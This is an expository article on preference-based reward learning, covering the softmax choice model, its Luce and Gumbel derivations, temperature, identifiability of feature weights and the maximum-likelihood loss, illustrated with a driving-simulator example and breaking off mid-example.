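# Learning a reward function from choices among several trajectories: maximum likelihood under the softmax choice model

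## What is a choice among K trajectories, and why is it modelled with a softmax?

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from a machine by having the person compare examples of its behaviour. These methods produce a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour a number, higher for behaviour the person likes better. Engineers can seldom write such a function by hand, because it has to settle trade-offs, such as speed against safety, that people recognise when they see them but cannot easily quantify. Demonstrations do not always help either. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) cites an earlier finding that people think they want an autonomous car to drive as they do, but actually want one that drives more defensively.

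The most common comparison shows a person two trajectories. In a larger query, the person sees K trajectories and picks the best one or ranks them. Learning a reward function from the answers requires a statistical model of how a person with a given reward function would answer. The usual model is the softmax, which economists call the multinomial logit.

### A query with three options

Suppose a passenger watches three short simulations of a car coming up behind a slower one. In A, the car stays in its lane and brakes. In B, it changes lane and overtakes, and in C, it squeezes past without leaving the lane. The passenger picks a favourite. This example is invented, but its features come from the driving simulator that Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) used in *Asking Easy Questions* for experiments with two options at a time.

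Each simulation is a trajectory, written τ: a finite sequence of states (where the cars are, how fast they move) and actions (steering, acceleration). The three trajectories together form the choice set. A feature map φ turns each trajectory into d numbers, and here d is 4. All four are averages over the trajectory:

- lane keeping, exp(−30a²), where a is the distance to the nearest lane centre, so that a car in the middle of a lane scores 1;
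- speed error, (v − 1)², where v is the car's speed and 1 is the target;
- heading, the cosine of the angle between the car and the road;
- proximity, exp(−7b² − 3c²), where b and c are the horizontal and vertical distances to the other car, so that the score approaches 1 as the cars come together.

The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, r(τ) = w·φ(τ). The weight vector w holds the d unknown numbers that the whole exercise is meant to find. Say that this passenger's weights are 2 for lane keeping, −3 for speed error, 1 for heading and −4 for proximity. With made-up but plausible feature values, the query looks like this:

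| Trajectory | Lane keeping | Speed error | Heading | Proximity | Reward | Probability of a pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, brakes | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 54.9% |
| B, overtakes | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 40.6% |
| C, squeezes past | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −1.0 | 4.5% |

The learner receives the feature columns and the passenger's choice of trajectory, but not the reward column. The softmax formula below gives the last column.

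Features are often defined for single steps. In *APReL*, a paper on a software library for this kind of learning, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) add up the features of all the steps, which makes the reward of a trajectory the sum of the rewards of its steps. They note that a feature can also describe the trajectory as a whole, because people compare whole trajectories. For example, a simulated robot in *Asking Easy Questions* tosses an object towards baskets, and its features include the greatest height the object reaches, which is not a sum over steps.

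The passenger can answer a query in two ways. In a best-of-K choice, they pick only the trajectory they prefer, so there are K possible answers. In a K-way ranking, they put all K trajectories in order, so there are K! possible answers, or six for three trajectories.

For a best-of-K choice from a choice set S, the softmax choice model gives option i the probability

P(τᵢ | S) = exp(r(τᵢ)) / [exp(r(τ₁)) + exp(r(τ₂)) + … + exp(r(τ_K))].

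For the passenger, the three exponentials are 4.48, 3.32 and 0.37. They sum to 8.17, and 4.48 divided by 8.17 gives the 54.9% in the table.

For a ranking, the usual assumption is that the person makes the same kind of choice over and over: pick the best, take it away, pick the best of what remains. If the labels follow the ranking, so that τ₁ comes first and τ₂ second, and rₖ is short for r(τₖ), the probability of the whole order is the product over positions k = 1, …, K of

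exp(rₖ) / [exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)].

This is the Plackett-Luce model. The order A, B, C has probability 0.549 × 3.32/(3.32 + 0.37), or about 49%. The final factor is always 1, because by then only one trajectory is left.

### Luce's derivation

Many other formulas would turn rewards into probabilities. Two lines of argument lead to this one, and they start from quite different places.

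The psychologist R. Duncan Luce began with a condition on behaviour that does not mention reward at all. Write P(i | S) for the probability that a person picks i from the set S, and assume that no option has probability zero. Luce's choice axiom holds that the odds between two options are the same whatever else is on offer:

P(i | S) / P(j | S) = P(i | {i, j}) / P(j | {i, j}), for every set S that contains both i and j.

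This property goes by the name of independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

The softmax follows quickly. Fix any trajectory as a reference, call it 0, and define the value v(i) of every other trajectory as the odds of i against the reference in a two-way choice; the reference itself gets the value 1. Now take a set S that contains i and j, and add the reference to it. By the axiom this leaves the odds of i against j alone. In the enlarged set those odds equal the odds of i against the reference divided by the odds of j against the reference, which by the axiom again is v(i)/v(j). So the probabilities within S stand in the ratios of the values, and since they must also add up to one, only one possibility remains:

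P(i | S) = v(i) / (sum of v(j) over all j in S).

Every v(i) is positive, so we can define the reward r(i) as its logarithm. Then v(i) = exp(r(i)), and the formula is the softmax. A different reference trajectory would multiply every value by the same constant. This would add a constant to every reward, and the factor would cancel in the ratio.

Under Luce's axiom, each option has a single positive value that does not depend on which other options are available. Writing this value as an exponential only relabels it. A further assumption is that the logarithm of the value is a weighted sum of known features, and nothing in Luce's argument supports it.

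Conversely, the softmax model implies IIA, because the odds between i and j are exp(r(i) − r(j)), which doesn't depend on any third option. The passenger's odds of A over B are exp(0.3), about 1.35 to 1. If C is removed, the probabilities of A and B become 57.4% and 42.6%, and the odds are still 1.35 to 1. Fitting a softmax to choices therefore assumes IIA, though people do violate it, most clearly when two options are nearly identical.

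### The derivation from noisy utility

The other argument starts inside the person's head. Each option has its reward, but at the moment of choice the person acts on the reward plus a random disturbance:

Uᵢ = rᵢ + εᵢ,

and picks the option with the largest U. Economists call this a random utility model. The choice probabilities depend on the distribution of the disturbances. They come out as a softmax if the disturbances are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like but lopsided distribution which, as Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, statisticians use to model extremes. The probability that a standard Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

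Fix the noisy utility of option i at some value u. Option i wins if all the others fall below u. The disturbances are independent, so the probability of this is a product:

∏ exp(−exp(−(u − rⱼ))) over all j other than i = exp(−e⁻ᵘ · sum of exp(rⱼ) over all j other than i).

The double exponential pays off at this point, since a product over options turns into a sum of exp(rⱼ) in the exponent. Next, multiply by the probability density of Uᵢ at u, which is exp(rᵢ) · e⁻ᵘ · exp(−e⁻ᵘ · exp(rᵢ)). The last factor supplies the missing term of the sum. With Z for the sum of exp(rⱼ) over all K options, the product is

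exp(rᵢ) · e⁻ᵘ · exp(−e⁻ᵘ · Z).

Integrating over every value of u gives the overall probability that i wins. Substituting t = e⁻ᵘ turns this integral into exp(rᵢ) times the integral of exp(−tZ) from t = 0 to infinity. The second integral equals 1/Z, so the probability is exp(rᵢ)/Z, the softmax.

Huijben and colleagues explain this more intuitively with waiting times. If students arrive at a poster presentation at an average rate of eight an hour and professors at two, the chance that the first visitor is a student is 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. The negative logarithm of an exponentially distributed waiting time is a Gumbel variable, so picking the option with the largest noisy utility is the same as picking the one that arrives first, where option i arrives at the rate exp(rᵢ). In the passenger's case, A arrives at a rate of 4.48, B at 3.32 and C at 0.37.

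The noise can be interpreted as the person's own inconsistency, so the passenger might answer differently if shown the same three simulations tomorrow. Economists have tended to prefer a second interpretation, in which the person knows quite well what he or she wants, and the noise stands for everything about the options that matters to the person but that the analyst's features leave out. The formula is the same under both interpretations, but the second makes the assumption of independent draws harder to justify, because two similar trajectories are likely to share whatever the features leave out.

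The assumption that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution rests more on convenience than on evidence. Normally distributed noise would be at least as natural, but it leads to the probit model, whose choice probabilities for several options with correlated noise have no closed form, so analysts approximate them by simulation. The two derivations establish only which assumptions are equivalent to a softmax, and experiments are needed to test whether people satisfy them. When Bıyık and colleagues introduce the softmax model for their driving study, they call it routine and cite work in neuroscience and psychology to support it.

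### Temperature

The standard Gumbel distribution has a variance of π²/6, so its standard deviation is about 1.28. (Its mean is about 0.58, but adding the same constant to every option doesn't affect the choice.) Using this distribution fixes the size of the noise, but real people's choices may be more or less noisy. If the disturbances are T times as large, the same calculation gives probabilities proportional to exp(r(τ)/T). T is called the temperature, a name from physics, where the same formula is the Boltzmann distribution. Robotics papers tend to use the inverse temperature, β = 1/T, and call it the rationality coefficient.

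For the passenger, a temperature of 3 flattens the probabilities of A, B and C to about 43%, 39% and 19%. At 0.5 they are 64%, 35% and 0.4%, and at 0.1 the passenger picks A 95% of the time. As T goes to infinity, all options become equally likely. As T goes to zero, the passenger always picks the best option, even if its reward is only slightly higher. Each answer then imposes hard constraints that the chosen trajectory's reward is at least as high as that of each of the others. With a linear reward and two options, the constraint rules out half of the space of possible weight vectors.

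Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a third motivation for the softmax. They consider a person who is content if their choice is, on average, within some tolerance of the best option. Many probability distributions over the options fit that description. The softmax is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond the description. A wider tolerance corresponds to a higher temperature.

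Most work sets T to 1, because w and T enter the formula only through the ratio w/T. Doubling both the weights and the temperature leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the two cases can't be distinguished from any number of choices. With T set to 1, the length of w reflects the noise level, and the more consistently a person chooses, the longer their weight vector. The direction of w gives the trade-offs between features. The raw weights of two people, or of one person in two experiments, are therefore not directly comparable. The alternative is to fix the length of w and let the temperature vary. Bıyık and colleagues draw the weights of their simulated users from vectors of length 1, and mention that learning the temperature can make features easier to design.

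Some evidence suggests that the temperature depends on the query format as well as the person. Basu, Singhal and Dragan ran a pilot with a few users on driving comparisons. They estimated each user's weights, then held them fixed and fitted β by maximum likelihood. The average β was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 when the query also asked which feature had mattered most to the preference. With these values, a user choosing between two trajectories that differ by half a unit of reward picks the better one about 69% of the time in the first format and 94% in the second. The pilot was small, and the two formats used different comparisons. The algorithm that generated the richer queries tended to select pairs that differ in only a few features, which may be easier to judge. Even so, the gap is wide enough that reusing a temperature from one query format in another is risky.

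*Asking Smarter Questions*, a robotics paper from October 2026, goes further and replaces the single rationality coefficient with a vector for each query, with one coefficient per feature. A coefficient of zero removes its feature from the choice probability, to represent a person who did not attend to that feature when answering.

### Two options, and full rankings

With K = 2 the softmax has two terms in its denominator, and dividing through by the numerator leaves

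P(τ₁ over τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model for pairwise comparisons in reward learning. The choice probabilities depend on the two feature vectors only through their difference, so the model is a logistic regression on feature differences with no intercept.

The Plackett-Luce formula for rankings describes repeated choice from the remaining options, but the same probabilities result from a single sorting, without fresh noise at every round. The person draws one Gumbel disturbance per trajectory, once, and sorts all K trajectories by noisy utility. From the winner's score, we learn only that the other scores are lower. *A∗ Sampling* (2014), a machine-learning paper on drawing random samples, shows that when independent Gumbel variables must all lie below a common bound, each one's probability of being the largest is still given by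 a softmax, regardless of the bound. Second place is therefore a softmax choice among the remaining K − 1 trajectories, third place a softmax choice among K − 2, and so on.

The model therefore gives the same probability that the passenger prefers A to B whether the passenger ranks all three trajectories or compares only those two. Three of the six possible orders place A above B, and their probabilities add up to 57.4%, which is the Bradley-Terry probability for A against B alone.

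The direction of the ranking matters, however. Suppose a person instead removes the worst trajectory first, chosen by a softmax on the negative rewards, and then the worst of those that remain. The order A, B, C then has a probability of 48.2%, compared with 49.4% under the Plackett-Luce model. The difference is small here, but the two procedures are different models, so it is better to ask for the best trajectory first when requesting a ranking.

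### Where the model came from

The formula is much older than reward learning. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the two-option version in 1952, in a paper on ranking by paired comparisons. Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior*, which contains the choice axiom, followed in 1959. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden set out what he called conditional logit analysis, in which the utility of an option is a weighted sum of its observed attributes, with the same weights for every option. This utility has the same form as the linear reward w·φ(τ). Transport planners were the first to apply such models, to questions such as who would drive to work and who would take the train, and McFadden received a Nobel prize in 2000 for the theory. Robin Plackett's 1975 paper on the analysis of permutations dealt with full rankings, hence the name Plackett-Luce.

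Roboticists adopted the model in the 2010s. Holladay and colleagues (2016) used it for pairwise comparisons that the robot chose. Sadigh and colleagues (2017) had the robot construct the trajectories from scratch and modelled the reward as linear in known features. Christiano and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear reward with a deep neural network. According to the history in *APReL*, papers by Palan and colleagues and by Bıyık and colleagues extended pairwise comparisons to best-of-K queries in 2019, and the APReL library added full rankings.

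Language models made the method much more widely known. To train InstructGPT, the instruction-following model it described in 2022, OpenAI sampled K responses to a prompt, had a human labeller rank them, fitted a reward model to the rankings and then trained the language model to score well on it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe this in the terms used here. The prompt is a state and the response is an action, so each trajectory has a single step. The feature map φ is the pre-trained network with its last layer removed, and w is the new last layer. They hold φ fixed in order to prove theorems, whereas OpenAI trained the whole network. The model with known features therefore describes the last layer of a modern reward model exactly but applies to the other layers only by analogy.

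### Other kinds of feedback as softmax choices

Besides answering queries, people give machines signals by demonstrating a task, pushing a robot's arm aside, switching the robot off or telling it what to do. Jeon and colleagues argue that a learner can interpret most of these signals as softmax choices too, which they call reward-rational choices. To do this, the learner needs the set of options from which the person was choosing, though the person often doesn't notice that there was a set. It also needs a grounding function, which maps each option to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories, because only trajectories have rewards. The probability of the observed behaviour is then proportional to the exponential of β times the expected reward of the corresponding trajectory or distribution.

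| Feedback | Options the person had | What an option translates into |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The trajectories on display | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, smoothly bent to pass through the corrected point |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | The path so far and then standing still, or the robot's full path |
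| Spoken instruction | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | All trajectories that fit the words, equally likely |
| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | The robot's trajectory for +1, the one the person expected for −1 |

A robot that treats being switched off as a choice between two trajectories can infer that standing still had a higher reward than whatever it was about to do, and apply that lesson in other situations, whereas a robot that merely stops learns nothing. The entry for punishment is based on experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how its performance compared with their expectations, so a learner that took +1 and −1 literally as amounts of reward would be misled. Jeon and colleagues had to modify the original methods for switching off and for praise and punishment to fit them into the scheme, and they do not claim that it covers every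 kind of feedback.

The main risk in inferring a reward from a person's choice is assuming the wrong set of options. A demonstrator chooses from a vast set that nobody wrote down, so the learner has to guess what it contains. If the guess is wrong, for instance because it includes motions the person could never have performed, the inferred reward will be less accurate. In a query with K trajectories, the designer shows the person the whole set, so the learner doesn't have to guess it, but it still has to assume that the person looked at all K.

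## What must be true of the features for the weights to be recoverable?

The weight vector w is identifiable if unlimited answers to the given queries would determine its value. This depends on the features and on which trajectories appear together in a query. If two weight vectors give every possible answer the same probability, no fitting method can distinguish them, however many answers to those queries are collected.

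### The assumptions

The usual theory, as Zhu and colleagues set it out, assumes that the feature map is known and fixed and that the reward is linear in the features. It also assumes that a trajectory's features are the sum of the features at each step, and that the features and weights are bounded.

Fixing φ leaves only the d weights to find. If the learner also had to find φ, it could double a feature and halve its weight without changing any reward, so the weights on their own would mean little. The fitting problem would also generally no longer be convex.

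The reward must be linear in the features, but each feature can be any function of the states and actions. The passenger's lane-keeping feature, exp(−30a²), for example, is nonlinear in the distance a. Linearity does require that a one-unit increase in a feature always changes the reward by the same amount, whatever the values of the other features. The four driving features therefore cannot represent a passenger who minds a near miss much more at high speed, and the designer would have to add a fifth, such as proximity multiplied by speed.

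Additivity is not needed to recover w, since the choice probabilities depend only on the totals φ(τ). A planner needs it later, to score behaviour one step at a time. If all clips have the same length, averaging a feature instead of summing it only rescales the weights, but if their lengths differ, the two give different models. An additive model also doesn't fit people who judge a trajectory by something other than its total, such as how it ends.

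The bounds ‖φ‖ ≤ L and ‖w‖ ≤ B keep every reward between −LB and LB, so two options can differ by at most 2LB. This matters because the learner gains little information from a query when one option is much better than the other. If two options' rewards differ by x, the variance of the answer is 1/(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which is 0.25 at a gap of zero, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. At a gap of 5 the person picks the better option 99.3% of the time, so the learner could have guessed the answer. The bounds keep this variance above a minimum, but that minimum is low for long trajectories. If L bounds the features of a single step, the gap can grow with the number of steps, which is why that number appears in the exponent in Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for trajectories.

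### Features that all the options share

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(w·φ(τᵢ)) gives

P(τᵢ | S) = 1 / [sum of exp(w·(φ(τⱼ) − φ(τᵢ))) over all j in S].

As with two options, the choice probabilities depend only on differences between feature vectors, so a query gives no information about the weight of a feature that has the same value for all K options. If it rains in all three of the passenger's simulations, the passenger's choice doesn't reveal how much they dislike rain.

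Economists meet this problem often enough that their software for fitting choice models checks for it. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for one such program, describes a warning that appears when a variable is the same for every alternative. One example is a traveller's age, which is the same whether the traveller takes the car or the bus. Age can't have a weight of its own, but the model can let the appeal of the bus depend on age. Similarly, rain multiplied by speed differs between a fast and a slow simulation even when the rain is the same in both.

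When a language model's responses to the same prompt are compared, adding the same amount to all their rewards doesn't change any choice probability, and this amount can differ from prompt to prompt. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes the same point about softmax behaviour: shifting all the scores in a state equally leaves the behaviour unchanged. A linear reward model produces scores that look comparable across prompts, but this depends on the assumption of linearity, which comparisons within a prompt never test. Zhu and colleagues note that the options in a query need not share a starting state, so a designer who wants to learn how rain affects the reward could show a wet drive next to a dry one.

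### Directions that the answers leave open

The log-odds of choosing option i over option j are w·(φ(τᵢ) − φ(τⱼ)). Two weight vectors w and w′ therefore give the same choice probabilities exactly when w − w′ is perpendicular to every feature difference within the observed choice sets. Recovering all d weights requires d such differences, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. A choice set of K options supplies at most K − 1 of these, so recovering four weights takes at least two queries with three options each, or four queries with two options each. This is the minimum for identification, and precise estimates take far more answers.

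The passenger's single query does not meet this condition. A second passenger with weights 0, −0.58, 0 and −4.46, who does not care about lanes or heading, would pick A, B and C with the same probabilities as the first, whose weights are 2, −3, 1 and −4. Repeating the query would never distinguish the two passengers, even though they want the car to drive differently. Given two trajectories that differ only by half a unit of lane keeping, the first passenger would pick the one with better lane keeping 73% of the time, and the second would pick it 50% of the time.

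A second query would probably settle that case. More queries don't help when two features always move together. Suppose that a designer includes both average speed, in metres per second, and distance covered, in metres, and that every clip lasts five seconds. Distance is then always five times speed. If a is the weight on speed and b the weight on distance, the choice probabilities depend only on a + 5b, and all of these weights fit equally well:

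| Weight on speed | Weight on distance | Value of one extra m/s in a 5-second clip | Value in a 10-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| −4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | −4 |

The ambiguity is harmless as long as clips last five seconds, because every row ranks every pair of clips the same way. With ten-second clips the rows disagree, and a planner using the last row would rank slower clips higher. The designer can drop one of the features, or vary the length of the clips so that one feature no longer determines the other.

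Additive rewards have a built-in ambiguity of this kind. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave every transition (a state, an action and the next state) its own reward and worked out what unlimited softmax comparisons would reveal if the temperature were known. If people compare fragments of any length, down to single steps, their answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur. If they compare only whole trajectories from the start, their answers reveal nothing about transitions that no trajectory reaches. The timing of the reward also remains ambiguous, because a bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it cancel in the total. Such changes to the reward, known as potential shaping, don't alter which behaviour is best in the environment, so they usually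 don't matter for planning. They do matter to someone who wants to use the learned reward to tell which moments the person liked.

### The scale of the weights

The answers don't determine the length of w separately from the temperature either. Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model* that the scale still exists even when the data don't identify it, and that this matters when applying the model in a specific context. For example, weights fitted to the answers of attentive people will overstate how consistently tired people choose.

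If the temperature is known, the frequency of a person's mistakes reveals the size of the gaps between rewards. A person who never made mistakes would choose the same way whether three options were worth 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 100. A softmax chooser would pick the middle option over the best one fairly often in the first case and almost never in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons are more ambiguous than noisy ones for this reason, but they warn that their result depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. If people's mistakes do not follow the softmax, the learned gaps between rewards are less trustworthy than the learned order.

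### The sum-to-zero constraint

To ensure that w is identifiable, Zhu and colleagues require its entries to sum to zero, written ⟨1,w⟩ = 0. The condition comes from a setting with one-hot features, where each option has its own feature, equal to 1 for that option and 0 for all the others, so w is a list of the options' rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no choice probability, so choices cannot determine w along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Requiring a sum of zero selects one list from the infinitely many that differ by a constant.

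Even there, the comparisons have to be connected, meaning that a chain of shared choice sets links every option to every other. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare an option from one pair with an option from the other, then raising the rewards of A and B by 1 and lowering those of C and D by 1 does not change the probabilities of these choices. The rewards also still sum to zero, so we cannot tell from the data whether A or C has the higher reward, even with the constraint.

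The constraint is unsuitable for arbitrary features. The passenger's weights sum to −4, so imposing it would rule out the true weights even if the queries had determined all four. The sum also has no meaning, because it depends on how the designer defined the features. Replacing proximity with a clearance score equal to 1 − proximity changes the weight of −4 to +4 and the sum to +4. In the example of speed and distance, the constraint gives a single answer, with weights of −0.25 on speed and 0.25 on distance, but measuring distance in kilometres would change these to about 1 and −1.

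According to Zhu and colleagues, the weights are recoverable in general if the feature differences span all d dimensions, or at least if no permitted weight vector has a component in a direction the differences miss. Where this fails, they add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to the matrix that measures the spread of the differences. Many practitioners do something similar by penalising long weight vectors, which selects the shortest w among those that fit equally well. This makes w unique, but the penalty rather than the person's choices determines its components in the directions the differences miss.

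### Features that the designer left out

So far we have assumed that φ includes every feature that matters to the person, and the difficulty has been separating the effects of different features. If φ omits a feature that matters, the learner gets definite but wrong weights.

Suppose that a passenger sees three clips whose speeds are 0, 1 and 2 units above the slowest. Each unit of speed is worth 1 to the passenger, and a clip with hard braking loses 1.5. The designer has not thought of braking and fits a weight for speed alone. In some of the queries, the fastest car also brakes hard. With unlimited answers, the fitted weight depends on how often this happens:

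| Share of queries in which the fastest car brakes hard | Fitted weight on speed (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.18 |

The fitted speed weight includes part of the passenger's dislike of braking. If hard braking accompanied the fastest clip every time and lowered the passenger's reward by 2 instead of 1.5, the speed weight would be exactly zero. If it lowered the reward by 3, the weight would be negative, and a planner would drive slowly for a passenger who likes speed, even on an empty road with no need to brake.

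Larger choice sets give the designer some chance of noticing the problem. In the bottom row of the table, the true probabilities of the slow, medium and fast clips are 19%, 51% and 31%, whereas the fitted model gives 27%, 33% and 40%. The model wrongly makes the fast clip the favourite instead of the medium one, and a designer who compared predictions with answers would see the error. If the passenger had only compared the medium clip with the fast one, a weight of −0.5 would have matched the answers perfectly, and the designer would have seen no sign of a problem.

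An omitted feature distorts the weights even when it is unrelated to the included features. If two clips differ by one unit of speed and chance decides which one contains the hard braking, the passenger picks the faster clip 38% or 92% of the time, depending on which clip has the braking. The average is 65%, which corresponds to a speed weight of 0.62. The omission acts as extra noise here and shrinks all the weights by roughly the same factor, so the trade-offs between the included features are preserved reasonably well. Correlation between the omitted feature and an included one does corrupt the trade-offs, but good query design can reduce that correlation for any nuisance feature the designer can name.

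### Where features come from

Roboticists usually write φ by hand. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* used seven driving features: distance from the lane centre, distance from the road's edge, heading, distance to other cars, speed, being in the right-hand lane, and not reversing. The weights for a short list like this are easy to identify from a modest number of queries, and people can inspect the result, but the list may omit a feature that matters.

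A program can choose the features from a longer list. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) started from the state variables of simulated robots and their products up to third order, and kept those that best predicted how probable a trajectory was among expert demonstrations. For a two-legged walker, they kept 16 features. A controller trained on the resulting reward scored 3,108 on the task's true reward, compared with 1,233 for the best of their hand-made features and 4,242 for the expert. On a simulated cheetah, the gain over hand-made features was much smaller (5,514 against 4,991). These results show that hand-picked lists can be poor, but not that the same selection would work on people's choices, because the method learns from demonstrations and the expert was itself a trained program.

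With a language model, d runs into the thousands. A network with 4,096 units in its last hidden layer needs at least 1,366 prompts with four responses each before the differences can span the space. In practice they may never span it because, as Zhu and colleagues remark, the features of meaningful prompts and responses tend to lie near a surface of much lower dimension. The individual weights also have no meaning of their own, since multiplying φ by any invertible matrix and adjusting w to compensate gives the same rewards with different weights. One can hope to recover only the reward of responses that resemble those in the data, and these may not include the best ones. The learned features are less likely than seven hand-written ones to omit something a labeller cares about, but they still may, because pre-training selects features for predicting text.

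### Learning a feature along with the weights

A compromise between these approaches is to keep the hand-written features and learn what they miss. Katz, Maleki and colleagues did this for the driving simulator in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, using four features much like the passenger's and a fifth computed by a small neural network. The network received the car's position across the road, its heading and speed, and its distance from the other car, and its output was bounded between −1 and 1. They trained the network and all five weights together to make the observed pairwise choices probable.

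Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries, 70 for training and 30 for validation, and then the same 75 test queries. For each driver, the researchers trained the network 40 times and kept the five versions that did best in validation. Compared with the hand-written features alone, adding the extra feature raised test accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception, user 3, already had the highest accuracy without it. The smallest gains amount to at most one or two of the 75 test queries and could be luck, but the largest are hard to explain unless the four hand-written features left something out.

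The optimal trajectories for 14 of the drivers were almost identical with the hand-written features but varied from person to person with the learned feature. With the learned feature, all except user 3's stayed on the road and avoided collisions.

The learned feature was harder to interpret than the earlier ones. For user 1 it was high when the car drove straight, low near the other car and off the road, and highest just to the left of the other car, so it overlapped with features already in the model. For some drivers it favoured turning right, and the weight on the hand-written heading feature was large enough to cancel this out. The heading weight then no longer measures how much the driver cares about heading, because the choices show only the combined effect of the two features.

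Learning a feature also moves the risk of omission to the network's inputs. User 1's feature treated positions in front of and behind the other car alike because the network received only the distance between the cars. When Katz and colleagues added an input indicating whether the gap was growing or shrinking, a preference for being in front appeared. The queries were similarly limited, because the researchers generated all of them, including the test set, using only the hand-written features. Anything else the drivers cared about therefore varied between the options only by accident.

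## How is the weight vector computed from the choices?

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the weight vector that makes the observed choices most probable. With known features and a linear reward, finding it is a convex problem. Any local minimum of the function to minimise is therefore also a global minimum, so two people who fit the same choices with different software should get the same weights. A few lines of calculus show why and also give the fitting algorithm.

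### The loss

Suppose that the learner has answers to n queries. Write φᵢⱼ for the features of option j in query i, and φᵢ* for the features of the option that the person picked. If the answers are independent given w, the probability of the whole data set is a product of n softmax probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, the loss to minimise:

ℓ(w) = sum over queries i of { log[exp(w·φᵢ₁) + … + exp(w·φᵢ_K)] − w·φᵢ* }.

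Each query increases the loss by the negative log of the model's probability for the actual answer. If the passenger from the first section picks A, which has a probability of 54.9%, the loss increases by 0.60. If the passenger picks C, which has a probability of 4.5%, it increases by 3.10.

A program that can fit best-of-K choices from sets of varying size can also fit rankings with the same formula, because a Plackett-Luce ranking of K trajectories counts as K − 1 independent best-of choices (*Spectral Survival Analysis*, 2025). For example, the ranking A, B, C is recorded as a choice of A from {A, B, C} and a choice of B from {B, C}.

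The learner computes the total features φ(τ) of each trajectory once, before fitting starts. Fitting then takes no more computation for a ten-minute drive than for a five-second one.

### The gradient and the curvature

Take one query and differentiate its logarithm term with respect to w. The result is

[sum of φⱼ exp(w·φⱼ) over all j] / [sum of exp(w·φⱼ) over all j] = sum of pⱼφⱼ over all j,

where pⱼ is the softmax probability of option j. This is the average feature vector under the model's choice probabilities; call it φ̄ᵢ(w) for query i. The other term, −w·φᵢ*, contributes −φᵢ*. Summing over queries gives

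∇ℓ(w) = sum over i of [φ̄ᵢ(w) − φᵢ*],

the features the model expects minus the features of the options the person picked. If people pick faster cars than the current weights predict, the speed component is negative, and reducing the loss means raising the weight on speed. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so the model's expected feature totals equal the observed totals. The R package in *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), which gives each item its own score, uses this fact as the stopping rule for its default algorithm: it compares observed with expected totals directly instead of watching for the likelihood to level off.

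For the second derivative, note that pⱼ changes with w at the rate pⱼ(φⱼ − φ̄). Differentiating the average therefore gives, for each query,

sum of pⱼφⱼφⱼᵀ over all j, minus φ̄φ̄ᵀ.

This is the covariance matrix of the features of an option drawn according to the model's choice probabilities. The Hessian of ℓ, its matrix of second derivatives, is the sum of these covariance matrices over the queries.

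The loss is convex. Its curvature in any direction v is vᵀ∇²ℓ(w)v, which equals the sum over queries of the variance of v·φ. Variances are never negative, so the curvature is never negative, and every local minimum is a global one.

The loss is strictly convex, and so has at most one minimum, if at least one of these variances is positive for every nonzero v. The softmax gives every option a positive probability, so the variance of v·φ within a query is zero only if all K options have the same value of v·φ. Strict convexity therefore fails exactly when some direction is unidentified in the sense of the previous section. This condition depends only on the features of the options in the queries, so a designer can check it before collecting any answers.

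Zhu and colleagues bound the curvature of the loss from below by rewriting the covariance as a sum over pairs of options, in which the pair (j, k) has weight pⱼpₖ. The bounds L and B from the previous section keep every weight above a minimum, so the curvature is at least a fixed multiple of the average spread of the feature differences. That multiple shrinks like exp(−4LB) as L and B grow.

The Hessian also measures the information in a choice. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) uses the same covariance formula for the Fisher information when a user picks a favourite among K generated images. The Hessian for such a choice doesn't depend on which option the person picked, so it equals the Fisher information exactly. With rankings it does depend on the answer, because the early picks determine which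 options remain for the later ones, so the Fisher information is the average of the Hessian over the possible orders.

### Ten choices from three options

A small example shows every step. Option A has the features (1, 0), option B has (0, 1) and option C has (0, 0), so the reward of A is w₁, the reward of B is w₂ and the reward of C is zero. A person sees the same three options ten times and picks A five times, B three times and C twice. The log-likelihood, which is −ℓ(w), is

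5w₁ + 3w₂ − 10 log(exp(w₁) + exp(w₂) + 1).

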